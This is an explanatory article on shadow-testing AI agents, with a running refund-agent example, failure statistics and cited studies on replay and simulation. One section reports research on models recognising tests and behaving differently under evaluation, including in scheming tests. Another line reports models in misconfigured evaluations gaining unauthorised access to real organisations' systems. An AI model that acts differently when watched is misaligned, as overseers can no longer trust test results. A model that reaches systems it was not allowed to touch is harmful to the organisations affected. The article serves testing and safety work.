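# Shadow Testing AI Agents for Rare Failures on Malformed Inputs and Ambiguous Instructions

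## What it means to shadow-test an AI agent

Shadow testing means running a new version of a program on real requests before anyone depends on its answers. The old and new versions receive the same requests, but only the old version's answers go to users. Engineers compare the two versions' answers. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, a page in the company's engineering playbook, describes this setup and calls the running system V-Current and its intended replacement V-Next.

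Shadow testing comes from web services, and engineers now apply it to AI agents. *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes four layers of testing for agents: single components, connections to other systems, complete tasks and, at the top, shadow tests. It puts shadow tests at the top because real data and traffic bring out behaviour that a staging environment (a private copy of the system) cannot reproduce. Shadow testing takes extra computing power because the model runs twice on each request.

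### A refund agent and its parts

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as databases, shells or web services. Suppose an online shop for kitchen goods has a customer-service agent with two tools, one that looks up an order and one that sends money back to the customer's card. The shop's rules allow the agent to refund a damaged item within 30 days of delivery, but a human employee has to approve any refund above $200.

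The model cannot move money by itself, because it produces only text. To make a refund, it writes a tool call, a short structured message with the name of the tool and the values to use, such as `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=40.00)`. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the tool's response to the text that the model receives next. The harness assembles that text from the shop's rules, the conversation so far and earlier tool responses. It also handles errors, for instance by trying again when a service fails to answer. A shop that changes the harness may well get a different agent, even if it keeps the same model.

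The production version is the one customers deal with today, and the candidate is the one the shop is considering for release. The candidate might contain a new model, or it might differ by one reworded sentence in the rules. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists new model releases, edited prompt templates and changed document collections among the things that can alter behaviour without any visible change to the surrounding application's code. So a shop that tests only when its programmers change code will leave some new versions untested.

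### One request through a shadow test

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The order contains a $40 kettle and a $60 toaster. The production version of the agent looks up the order, refunds $40 and apologises, which resolves the matter for the customer.

Meanwhile, a program in front of the agent has sent a copy of the message to the candidate, which also looks up the order. The lookup only reads data, so the test harness can let the call through or answer it from a saved copy. The candidate then writes a tool call for a $100 refund. The harness records the call without passing it to the payment service and returns the kind of response the service would have sent, so the candidate can continue. The candidate writes a polite message to the customer, which the harness stores but does not send.

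The test produces a trace, an ordered record of what the model received and wrote, including every tool call and response. Engineers, or a program they wrote, compare it with the production version's trace. The two apologies are worded differently, which is harmless, but the candidate wrongly refunded $60 more because it included a toaster that nobody complained about. A difference between traces shows engineers where to look, but they still have to work out which version was right, since on another request the production version could be at fault.

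### Mirroring, replay, canary releases and A/B tests

In the kettle case, the candidate received a copy of the request as it arrived, which is called mirroring. Istio, an open-source system for routing traffic between services, has this built in. It sends a copy of the live request to a second service without making the user wait for that service's response. By default Istio discards those responses, so a team that wants to compare answers has to store them itself. With mirroring, the candidate handles current customers' requests under current data and load. But each request arrives only once, and the order it concerns may have changed an hour later.

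Replay means running the candidate later on recorded requests or conversations. OpenAI's deployment simulation is a current example. The shop can replay the kettle request fifty times, replay only the complaints that mention gift cards, or run the same batch again after a fix. But recordings become outdated, and they won't include questions about products the shop started selling last week. The shop also has to restore the order data to its state at the time of the request. Otherwise, the candidate will see that the kettle has already been refunded.

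Neither method shows how a customer would have responded to the candidate. If the candidate asks for a photograph of the crack and the production version did not, the customer's next message, live or recorded, contains no photograph because it replies to the production version. Testers can limit this problem by giving the candidate a fixed opening portion of the recorded conversation, called the prefix, and judging only the candidate's next turn.

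To see how customers respond to the candidate, the shop has to let some of them use it. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary release as "a partial and time-limited deployment of a change in a service and its ...". A few customers get the new version, which issues real refunds, while the rest stay on the old one. This limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. In Google's example, the new version fails on 20% of requests and gets 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The fault is easy to see on a chart that shows each version separately.

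Rarer faults are harder to catch with a canary. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and the candidate gets one in 1,000 wrong, mirroring all the traffic should reveal about ten failures a day. A canary given 5% of the traffic would reveal about one every two days, and each failure would reach a real customer.

An A/B test also divides users between two versions, usually at random, to compare outcomes such as the share of customers who complain again within a week. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and the two work in much the same way, but they usually differ in purpose. A canary is meant to catch breakage quickly, whereas an A/B test runs for as long as it takes to measure which version does better. An A/B test could show that customers dislike the candidate's correct replies, which a shadow test can't do because no customer reads them. But the averages in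 an A/B test can hide a fault that affects one customer in a thousand.

For high-risk uses, Zhou suggests first running a language-model feature alongside the existing workflow, recording its outputs but not acting on them. For features that directly influence what users do, Zhou also suggests limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed in advance.

### Rare inputs and rare failures

Four terms cover most of the trouble that a shadow test of the refund agent is meant to find.

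- An edge case is a rare input or combination of conditions that the agent's designers did not plan for. A customer paid for a blender partly by gift card and partly by a credit card that has since expired, and now wants the money back.
- A malformed input is data that breaks the expected form. The order service returns a record that stops halfway through the list of items.
- An underspecified instruction is a request that is ambiguous or incomplete. "Refund the mug" is ambiguous when the order holds two mugs at different prices. "I want my money back", with no order number, is incomplete.
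- An integration quirk is undocumented or unexpected behaviour where the agent meets another system. The payment service sometimes reports a timeout after it has in fact paid, so that a second attempt pays the customer twice.

The kinds overlap, and a half-finished order record may well be an edge case too. In each kind, the input or the circumstances are unusual. An agent can also occasionally fail on an ordinary request, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

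Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Say that one request in 5,000 involves a split payment with an expired card, and that the candidate gets every one of them wrong. Say also that plain requests to refund a single damaged item make up 20% of traffic, and that the candidate gets one in 1,000 of those wrong. The prevalence of a failure, meaning the share of all runs in which it occurs, is the share of traffic that the input makes up, multiplied by the chance of failure on that input:

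- split payments: 1/5,000 × 1 = 0.02%
- ordinary refunds: 1/5 × 1/1,000 = 0.02%

At 10,000 requests a day, each problem causes about two failures daily, so a dashboard that counts only failures would show no difference between them. To find the split-payment fault, the shop needs an order that triggers it. A single run then reproduces the fault, but repeated runs of a test set without such an order will never expose it. The ordinary refund is almost certainly in the test set already, and passes. Each run has a 0.1% chance of showing the fault, so even 1,000 runs have only about a 63% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Real traffic helps with both problems because it includes odd inputs and repeats common ones many times.

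### Where the method comes from

An early form of shadow testing was the dark launch. Facebook (2008) described how it prepared to switch on chat for 70 million users practically overnight. For a time before the release, ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, checked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without showing users any sign of chat. Facebook mainly wanted to find out whether the servers could handle the load, and whether the answers were right was secondary. The messages were not copies of real ones, because nobody could chat yet.

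Tools that compared answers became public in the following decade. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes one that the company released in September of that year. Diffy sends each request to three copies of a service: the candidate, the last version known to be good, and a second copy of that good version. The second good copy is there to measure noise. If a response contains a random true-or-false value, the two good copies will agree with each other and the candidate will differ from them on a quarter of requests, even if there is no bug. Diffy therefore counts, over all requests, how often the good copies disagree with each other and how often the candidate disagrees with the good version, and it ignores a difference when the two rates are about equal.

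The code-hosting company GitHub built a similar comparison into the program itself. Its library Scientist reached version 1.0 in February 2016, according to InfoQ's *GitHub's Scientist Aims to Help Refactoring Critical Paths* (2016). The library runs the old and new code in random order, records any mismatch and returns only the old code's result, according to GitHub's *Scientist*. If the new code crashes, the library records the crash and the user notices nothing. GitHub used the library when rewriting the code that decides who may open which repository, where a mistake could expose private work. When the engineers looked into mismatches, they usually found a bug in the new code, but sometimes the old code or the stored data was wrong.

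Carmakers came to the same idea but used different terms for it. In October 2016, Tesla announced that its new cars would run self-driving software in "shadow mode" to log when the software might have avoided or caused an accident (Chapman, 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*). In a later letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International printed in February 2018, Tesla said that the features ran in the background without touching the controls and that it compared them with what drivers did. The letter is Tesla's own account, and it describes how the method worked but does not include the number of faults the method found.

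### What changes with agents

Twitter built Diffy on the premise that two versions of a service can be treated as equivalent if they return similar responses to a large and varied enough set of requests. For a web service, "similar" can mean identical apart from a timestamp or two. Two runs of the refund agent can both be correct with hardly a sentence in common, so AWS advises teams to compare the meaning of an agent's outputs instead of requiring exact matches. In the kettle case, comparing amounts, order numbers and final order status is more useful than comparing apologies.

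An agent's actions are harder to shadow-test than its wording, and both Diffy and Scientist avoided them. GitHub used Scientist only on code that reads data, and warned that it is dangerous to let a candidate write to the same database as the old code. Twitter's Diffy by default ignores the types of web request that normally create, change or delete data. A shadow test of the refund agent with the same limits would leave out the refunds, which are the reason for the test. Microsoft lists "zero impact" on production as an advantage of shadow testing, but with an agent this holds only while the harness intercepts every call that would change something.

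Even when the harness intercepts the candidate's calls, the test can distort the candidate's behavior, because an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Suppose the candidate issues a refund and then looks up the order to confirm it. The harness has intercepted the refund, so the order record shows no refund, and the candidate may reasonably try again. The trace then contains a double refund that the test caused. If the production version issues the refund first, the candidate may instead read the updated record and decline a refund it would otherwise have made. Google says more generally that copied traffic is a poor guide to risk in systems that keep state, because the two versions can influence each other in unexpected ways.

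Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, call the open loop a major drawback of shadow mode in automated driving. The software under test might have steered differently from the human driver, but the other cars in the recording still move as they did on the day. The comparison can then register a collision and mark the software as dangerous, even though a real driver in the other car might have braked. The paper proposes playing back the recording for as long as the software stays close to what the human driver did. Once the two diverge beyond a set threshold, simulated road users replace the recorded ones and respond to the software's choices.

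For an agent, the simulated road users are replaced by a tool simulator, a program (often another language model) that supplies the response a real tool would have given. After the candidate's $40 refund, the simulator must show $40 refunded in the order record for the rest of the run. Weber and colleagues caution that the validity of the simulated road users is crucial to their method, and the same applies to a simulated payment service. If it accepts a refund that the real service would have refused, the candidate's mistake will look like a success.

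## Why real use turns up cases that a test set misses

Much of the advantage of a shadow test comes from volume. Suppose the kitchen shop has a test set of 300 requests, while its customers send 10,000 a day. In five days, the candidate will receive 50,000 requests, and some of them will be unlike anything in the test set.

If a case makes up a share p of traffic, the chance that a randomly chosen request is something else is 1 − p. The chance that n requests in a row are all something else is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of meeting the case at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the split payments with an expired card, p is 1/5,000, which gives:

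- 300 requests: 1 − 0.9998^300, or about 6%
- 50,000 requests: 1 − 0.9998^50,000, or more than 99.99%

A tester needs about 3/p requests for a 95% chance of seeing a case at least once, where p is the probability that a request contains it. Here that is 15,000 requests, or a day and a half of the shop's traffic.

A failure appears only if the case occurs and the candidate gets it wrong. The same formula gives the chance of seeing a failure if p is multiplied by the chance that the candidate fails on the case. If the candidate gets one split payment in ten wrong, the failure occurs on average once in 50,000 requests. The chance of seeing it is then about 63% in 50,000 requests and 0.6% in 300.

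The formula assumes the requests are independent random draws from traffic. If an employee thought of split payments and wrote a test for them, the test set contains that case, so the 6% applies to cases nobody thought of. Odd cases also come in clusters. Gift-card problems peak after Christmas, and five days of traffic in June could easily contain none of them.

### The long tail

The shop could deal with one rare case by writing one test. But suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd request, such as a customer wanting a refund for a free gift or quoting an order number from a different shop. If each kind makes up one request in 100,000, together they make up 1% of traffic, or 100 requests a day.

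If the shop draws its 300 tests at random from this traffic, about three of them will be odd, nearly always of three different kinds. The test set therefore misses about 997 of the 1,000 kinds, even though it appears to cover unusual requests. With 100,000 requests, each kind has a 63.2% chance of turning up, so the candidate receives about 632 kinds. The other 368 still make up 0.37% of traffic, so about 37 of the next day's requests will be of a kind the candidate has not received before.

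No single fault in such a tail accounts for much of the failure rate. If the candidate fails on half of the 1,000 kinds, it fails on 0.5% of all requests, but fixing one kind lowers that rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

A bigger test set of 100,000 requests drawn from the shop's real traffic would fix the volume problem, but it would be a replay of that traffic, and nobody would have written down the right answers.

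### Requests that an agent passes only sometimes

Even a test of an ordinary request can mislead, because an agent that passes once may fail on another run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

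They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

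Each model attempted each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2s − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, because the result is the same every time. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, but injected tool faults made little difference to most. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for the kitchen shop.

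Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and they acknowledge that another harness could produce different results. Still, a test set that runs each task once, in one wording, leaves out most of what they measured. Real customers naturally repeat and reword requests. A test team can do this too, so a bigger test set would help if the extra runs repeat and reword the tasks it already has.

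### Clean inputs

Test authors write the inputs they can imagine and tend to write them neatly. A test author might type "I'd like a refund for the kettle in order 4417", while a customer might paste in an email thread that mentions three orders and complains about one of them.

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes the same gap in secret scanning, which looks for passwords and access keys that programmers have accidentally left in their code. GitHub wanted a language model to filter out false alarms. GitHub warns that a cleaned-up dataset may leave out ambiguous cases, fill in context that would be missing in real use, and remove nearby values that could distract the model. In its simplified example, the model has to judge a string named `candidate_value`. A harmless string two lines above is named `example_token`, which sounds more like a credential. The model may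 then give a plausible explanation of the wrong string, a mistake it can't make in a test with only one string.

The real data also had unreliable labels. A developer who closed an alert may have decided that it was false, but may also have replaced the key, accepted the risk or just wanted to get on with other work. Similarly, the shop would be wrong to assume that every undisputed refund was correct.

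GitHub reports 95% fewer false alarms on its offline dataset, while the share of real secrets that the system caught stayed within a preset limit. GitHub considered this result enough to justify an online experiment, but not proof of how the system would behave in every production situation. The system only classifies strings, so the results are not evidence about agents that take actions.

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models in a setting closer to the refund agent, as support agents for a simulated retailer of computer parts. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the database listed the brand as "VortexLabs". The search returned nothing, and three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched by product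 name instead. A test author who copies the brand name from the database will never trigger this failure.

If a test set's inputs are too clean, having the same people write more tests does little to help, because the new inputs will be just as clean. GitHub kept its test inputs close to production and then added synthetic cases based on realistic failures, such as placeholders and lookalike values.

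### Conditions that combine

The test set may contain a gift-card refund, a late delivery and a damaged item, but no order with all three. If ten features of an order can each take four values, there are just over a million combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10^20 possible settings.

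They also found that conventional software rarely needs so many tests. They compared failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA data system, and none took more than six conditions to trigger. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in the 109 medical-device recalls that had enough detail to analyse. One test covers many pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen orders could cover every pair of values in the shop's million combinations.

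A bigger test set designed to cover the combinations can fix much of this problem. But Kuhn and colleagues caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, and an agent's run is a sequence of events. The method also requires conditions with a short list of values, and customers phrase complaints in too many ways for a short list.

### State and long histories

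Some failures appear only after a series of events that short tests don't include. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed its programming agent, Claude Code, to drop old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The agent was supposed to do this once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it kept doing so on every later turn and gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw the agent forget things and repeat itself.

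According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after users complained and engineers spent more than a week tracing the cause.

A thousand more five-minute test conversations would not have exposed this bug, but one with a pause of over an hour and several turns afterwards might have. Replay also misses such bugs if it skips the pauses between recorded messages.

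### Heavy load

A test set often runs on a quiet system. On the day of a big sale, the shop's agent works under different conditions:

- The payment service takes longer to respond than the harness is willing to wait, so the call times out.
- The order service limits how many calls it accepts per minute and refuses the rest.
- The harness retries the failed calls, which adds to the load and may pay a customer twice.
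- A customer who is tired of waiting phones an employee, who refunds the kettle after the agent has looked up the order and before it sends the money.

None of this is in the customer's message. The problem depends on what else is happening at the time, so the shop can save every request from the sale, rerun them one at a time, and still fail to reproduce it.

Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, describe a load problem that depended on the structure of agents' requests. The researchers, from IBM and Red Hat, were preparing to serve four large open-weight models on llm-d, a platform that spreads requests over several copies of a model. They first tuned the platform with public traces (recordings of other people's traffic). Then they ran real agents on benchmark tasks, recorded every model call in full and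 replayed the calls at increasing load.

With the captured traces, the platform handled about half as many simultaneous sessions before performance fell off, and its throughput was about 60% of that estimated from the public traces. The captured traces also exposed a fault in the router, the program that chooses which copy of the model gets each request. The router gives priority to a copy that has already processed the beginning of a request, because that copy can reuse that work. It also has a rule meant to steer requests away from busy copies.

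All the captured sessions in this test began with the same block of tool definitions, about 17,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The router therefore sent most of the traffic to the first few copies that had processed this block, leaving the others almost idle. The rule about busy copies failed to correct this because it used a rough estimate of the number of tokens. Using an exact count fixed the imbalance before deployment. The fault had not appeared with the public traces because their sessions did not all begin with the same text.

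These captured traces came from benchmark tasks, so they only approximate real use. Gretz and colleagues compared request lengths in four captured sets and the public set with those of about 2.2 million requests on one of their deployments. All four captured sets were closer to the deployment than the public set was, but none matched it. The routing fault was a problem of speed and capacity, and the paper does not show that it made agents' answers worse, although slow responses could well cause timeouts in a harness.

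Faults in the serving system can also affect a model's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a bug in August 2025 sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A separate bug returned wrong results only when a server processed certain numbers of requests together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

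Load can also make requests fail. In January 2026, a configuration mismatch spread traffic unevenly across the servers for Claude Opus 4.5 and overloaded some of them, raising error rates for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026).

More test requests won't reproduce such problems unless the shop also sends them at realistic rates and in a realistic mixture. Longer runs may also add little. Gretz and colleagues measured which lines of the serving software each workload executed. A one-hour replay reached 33 lines that a 20-minute replay had missed, but missed 32 that the shorter one had reached. They conclude that testers who want to reach more of the code should spend the time on different workloads.

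In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) studied bug reports from five conventional applications to see how many failures better testing before release could prevent. They judged that about 70% of the faults were intrinsically hard to detect at design time. That percentage should not be applied to agents, but it is a reason to doubt that a team can catch such failures just by writing more tests.

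### Tests that look like tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently. The candidate could handle a refund for "Jane Doe, 1 Test Street" more carefully than one for a real customer.

OpenAI measured how easy its own tests are to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected runs of GPT-5.2 from real production conversations, replayed conversations and six groups of conventional tests. They then gave each run to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from production or a test.

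This detector labelled 98.9–100% of the runs in each conventional group as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. Many of the production conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

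A test that is easy to recognise can still give a correct result. Williams and colleagues asked the detector directly whether it was looking at a test, but the model that did the task was not asked. When they searched that model's written reasoning for signs that it thought its alignment was being evaluated, they found none in the coding and mathematics tests, although the detector had recognised nearly all of them. The signs were more common in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, appearing in 26.8% of runs that tested for scheming (pursuing hidden goals), compared with 0.018% of production conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. They also report that in such tests this awareness more often seemed to affect what the model decided. But a model can notice a test without writing that down, so neither the detector's results nor the signs in the reasoning establish how much the model's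 behaviour changed.

The percentages for production and replay are similar, which means that replay avoids most of the obvious clues that something is fake. But these were ChatGPT conversations without file attachments, and an agent that makes dozens of tool calls has more chances to detect such clues.

### Severe failures that traffic rarely triggers

Ordinary traffic is an inefficient way to find severe but very rare failures. Suppose one customer in a million writes an amount as "150,00", with a decimal comma, and one time in ten the candidate then refunds $15,000 without asking for approval. That is one failure in 10 million requests, so at 10,000 requests a day, the shop would need more than eight years of traffic for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who thinks of the decimal comma can run that request 50 times in an afternoon and have a better than 99% chance of seeing the failure.

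Even a large test can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%. With roughly 700,000 conversations, they set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, assuming that their audit notices every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They suggest that future versions could sample more of the risky conversations and then correct the estimated rates for the bias.

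Past traffic also contains few requests for things the old agent could not do. If the candidate has a new tool for changing delivery addresses, the recordings will contain hardly any requests to change one. And a fraudster who finds a wording that gets money out of the agent will keep using it, however rare it was before.

For these reasons, Williams and colleagues still consider conventional tests crucial for severe, rare risks. In a small example from Gretz and colleagues, a targeted test reached code that replays of recorded traffic had missed. The serving software could move saved data from the graphics processor to ordinary memory and back, but none of the researchers' 24 runs, six of them replays, executed the code for moving it back. That code runs only when active sessions need more memory than the processor has and users return after a long enough gap. The researchers built an artificial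 workload that met both conditions, and it executed 124 lines that no earlier run had reached.

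## Setting up a shadow run that is realistic and changes nothing

The shop's engineers set up a shadow run in six stages. They choose the traffic, remove personal data, restore the starting state, block outside effects, supply tool responses and record every step. Blocking a refund is fairly easy, but giving the candidate a believable response to a refund that never happened is much harder. A poor response can cause failures that no customer would encounter, or hide failures that would affect many customers.

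### Deployment simulation in five steps

In June 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for replaying conversations with a candidate, which it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a short account of it, and Williams and colleagues set out the five steps in full:

1. The testers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the production version. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, as the prefix, and delete what followed.
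2. The candidate writes the next turn, in an environment as close to production as the testers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new turns for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the testers' list.
4. The testers add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that a grader (a language model used as a judge) will follow for each kind. The share of turns that the grader flags is their forecast for production.
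5. After the release, the testers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

One turn can include many steps. In the kettle case, the order lookup, the refund and the apology all belong to the same turn, and a programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run.

The prefix stays fixed, including everything the production version wrote in it. Suppose the production version responded to a customer's first message by asking which mug she meant, and she replied "the blue one". The candidate receives both the question and the reply, so the conversation still makes sense. If the candidate had answered her first message itself, it might have refunded the wrong mug without asking. A run that starts from that message can catch the mistake, but it stops before the candidate has to deal with the consequences.

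*ToolPRMBench* (2026) describes the same trade-off in collecting examples of agents' mistakes. A fixed history isolates a single wrong step, but errors that spread over several steps appear only if the agent runs freely from the start. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The same may not hold for the agent of a shop whose refunds usually take four or five messages.

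### Choosing the traffic

If the shop wants to know how often the candidate fails, every request should have the same chance of being selected. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages this way, so a conversation with ten user messages was ten times as likely to supply a given draw as a conversation with one.

A uniform sample is mostly routine requests, but recordings contain signs of trouble that can guide a search for new failures. The harness may have retried a call or failed to parse a tool response. The customer may have corrected the agent ("no, the other mug") or abandoned the task halfway.

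Say that requests with such signs make up 2% of traffic, and that the candidate gets 3% of them wrong and 0.1% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.158%. If the shop can afford 10,000 runs, it could divide them in two ways:

- A uniform sample contains about 200 troubled requests and 9,800 others, and produces about 6 failures on the troubled ones and 10 on the others.
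- A sample with 5,000 of each produces about 150 failures on the troubled requests and 5 on the others.

The even split gives the engineers 25 times as many failures on troubled requests. But its raw failure rate is 155 in 10,000, or 1.55%, which is about ten times too high. To correct this, they weight each run by its group's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample. Runs on troubled requests get a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and all other runs get a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted count is 150 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96 = 15.8 failures per 10,000, or 0.158%, which is the true rate.

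Reweighting makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, because the estimate now depends heavily on about five ordinary failures that each count almost double. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, rises from 0.040 to 0.044 percentage points. Reweighting also can't help with a group the shop didn't sample at all.

Signs of trouble show where the production version had problems, but the candidate may have problems elsewhere. The kettle request has no such signs, because the production version refunded the right amount and the customer was satisfied. A sample of only requests with such signs would have missed the candidate's $100 refund.

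The period from which traffic is drawn also matters. Williams and colleagues used long stretches of traffic and later suspected that the most recent traffic would have been a better guide. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in production than it did between successive models. Changes to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) may explain part of that variation.

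### What exclusions hide

The ChatGPT study covered about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, conversations from employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API requests from other companies' software, and the programming agent Codex. Because of technical limits, they also left out every conversation with a file attachment. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

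Leaving out attachments is a serious omission in a study of malformed inputs, because the study then can't show how the candidate handles truncated PDFs or spreadsheets in the wrong encoding. API traffic is also likely to contain odd inputs, since programs can send text that no person would type.

Exclusions also bias the measured failure rate. Suppose 8% of the shop's customers attach a photograph, and the candidate mishandles 2% of those requests and 0.1% of the others. A shadow run without attachments will show a failure rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 0.08 × 2% + 0.92 × 0.1%, or about 0.25%.

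Requiring complete recordings can have a similar effect. In a separate test on programming agents, Williams and colleagues used only sessions where they had the full state of the code. Sessions with missing or damaged state may well give an agent the most trouble. The shop should at least count the requests it excludes, note the reason for each, and write tests by hand for the missing kinds.

### Removing personal data

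OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifiable information before using the conversations, and published only aggregate figures. An agent's recordings usually contain more than a chat does, because they include tool calls and responses with addresses, card details and sometimes passwords. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records and replays agent runs. The tool removes secrets before it stores anything, but keeps the structure that later tests rely on.

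Careless cleaning can remove the edge case along with the personal data. If an apostrophe in a customer's surname breaks a database query, replacing O'Neill with Smith hides the fault. A program that changes "150,00" to "150.00" removes the decimal comma that would have led to a $15,000 refund. The replacement should have the same form as the original, including its odd characters and mistakes.

The replacements also have to be consistent. If the cleaning program changes order 4417 to 8203 in the conversation but not in the order database, the test itself will make the candidate's lookup fail. Obvious placeholders may also reveal to the candidate that it is in a test.

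### Fixing the starting state

If the engineers replay the kettle request six weeks later and the harness gives the candidate the current date, the 30-day limit will have passed and the candidate will correctly refuse. The refusal will look like a mistake when it is compared with the production version's trace.

The starting state therefore includes the date, the order record, the stock levels and any notes the agent keeps about customers. It also includes the shop's rules as they stood that day, unless the shop wants to test new rules. Chawla and Koul warn that a recorded step is a faithful substitute only if its output depends on its recorded input, so a step that reads a clock or a database outside that input needs care.

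*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) shows how closely a restored state can reproduce a tool's original responses. The researchers had logs from agents that answered questions by running a simulation program. They rebuilt each input file as it had been during the original run and gave it to the same version of the program. Of the 5,009 stored reports they checked, 4,971 were identical to the new ones, and the other 38 differed only in line order. But that program always computes the same result from the same files. A payment service's responses also depend on banks and other customers, so the shop can't expect to reproduce them nearly as well.

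The software that runs the model has to match production too. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch between simulation and production in their ChatGPT study came from generating the candidate's turns with a different pipeline from the one that served users. They have since corrected this.

### Blocking outside effects

Telling the candidate in its prompt not to issue real refunds would change the behaviour under test, and the candidate might ignore the instruction. It is safer to give the test harness no credential that can move money. Engineers who use mirroring must also check what else they are copying, because a web request may carry the customer's login token, and a candidate with a valid token could act in the customer's name. The copying program should remove the token or replace it with one that works only on test systems.

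The test environment should also refuse every outgoing connection except those to a short list of test services, and engineers should try to break out of it before the run starts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had allowed the company's models to gain unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

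Duplicate writes are easy to overlook because an agent changes more than refunds. The kettle refund may also trigger a confirmation email, a support ticket and an adjustment to the stock count. Even a tool that appears only to read may change data, for example by marking a customer's message as read so that no employee opens it. If the candidate's activity goes into the shop's ordinary statistics, every mirrored request will count twice. And if the agent keeps notes on customers, the production version could read the candidate's mistaken notes.

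A shadow run can also harm customers by using up capacity, even if it writes no data. Say the order service accepts 60 calls a minute and the production version makes 40 at busy times. If the candidate receives the same requests and makes another 40, the service will refuse 20 calls a minute, some of them from real conversations. Mirroring only a quarter of the traffic would keep the total within the limit, at 50. The shop could also give the candidate its own copy of the order database or replay the requests at night, although neither would reproduce the conditions of a busy day.

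### When the recorded response no longer fits

In the kettle recording, the production version requested a $40 refund and the payment service confirmed $40. The candidate requests $100, and the recording contains no response to that. If the harness returns the old confirmation anyway, the candidate will read that only $40 of its $100 went through. Everything it does after that, which may include sending another $60 or apologising to the customer for a shortfall, will be a reaction to a result that could not have happened.

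How much this matters depends on what the engineers want to replay. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguish three modes:

- Narrate steps through the record without running anything.
- Mock gives a new model or prompt the recorded tool outputs and compares its conclusions with the old ones.
- Live carries out the original plan on today's systems, which may have changed.

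Mock replay can work well for testing whether a new model draws the right conclusion from the same evidence. One example is an agent that investigates database failures, though a full evaluation is so far only planned. A refund agent that chooses its own tool calls may start with a call that isn't in the recording.

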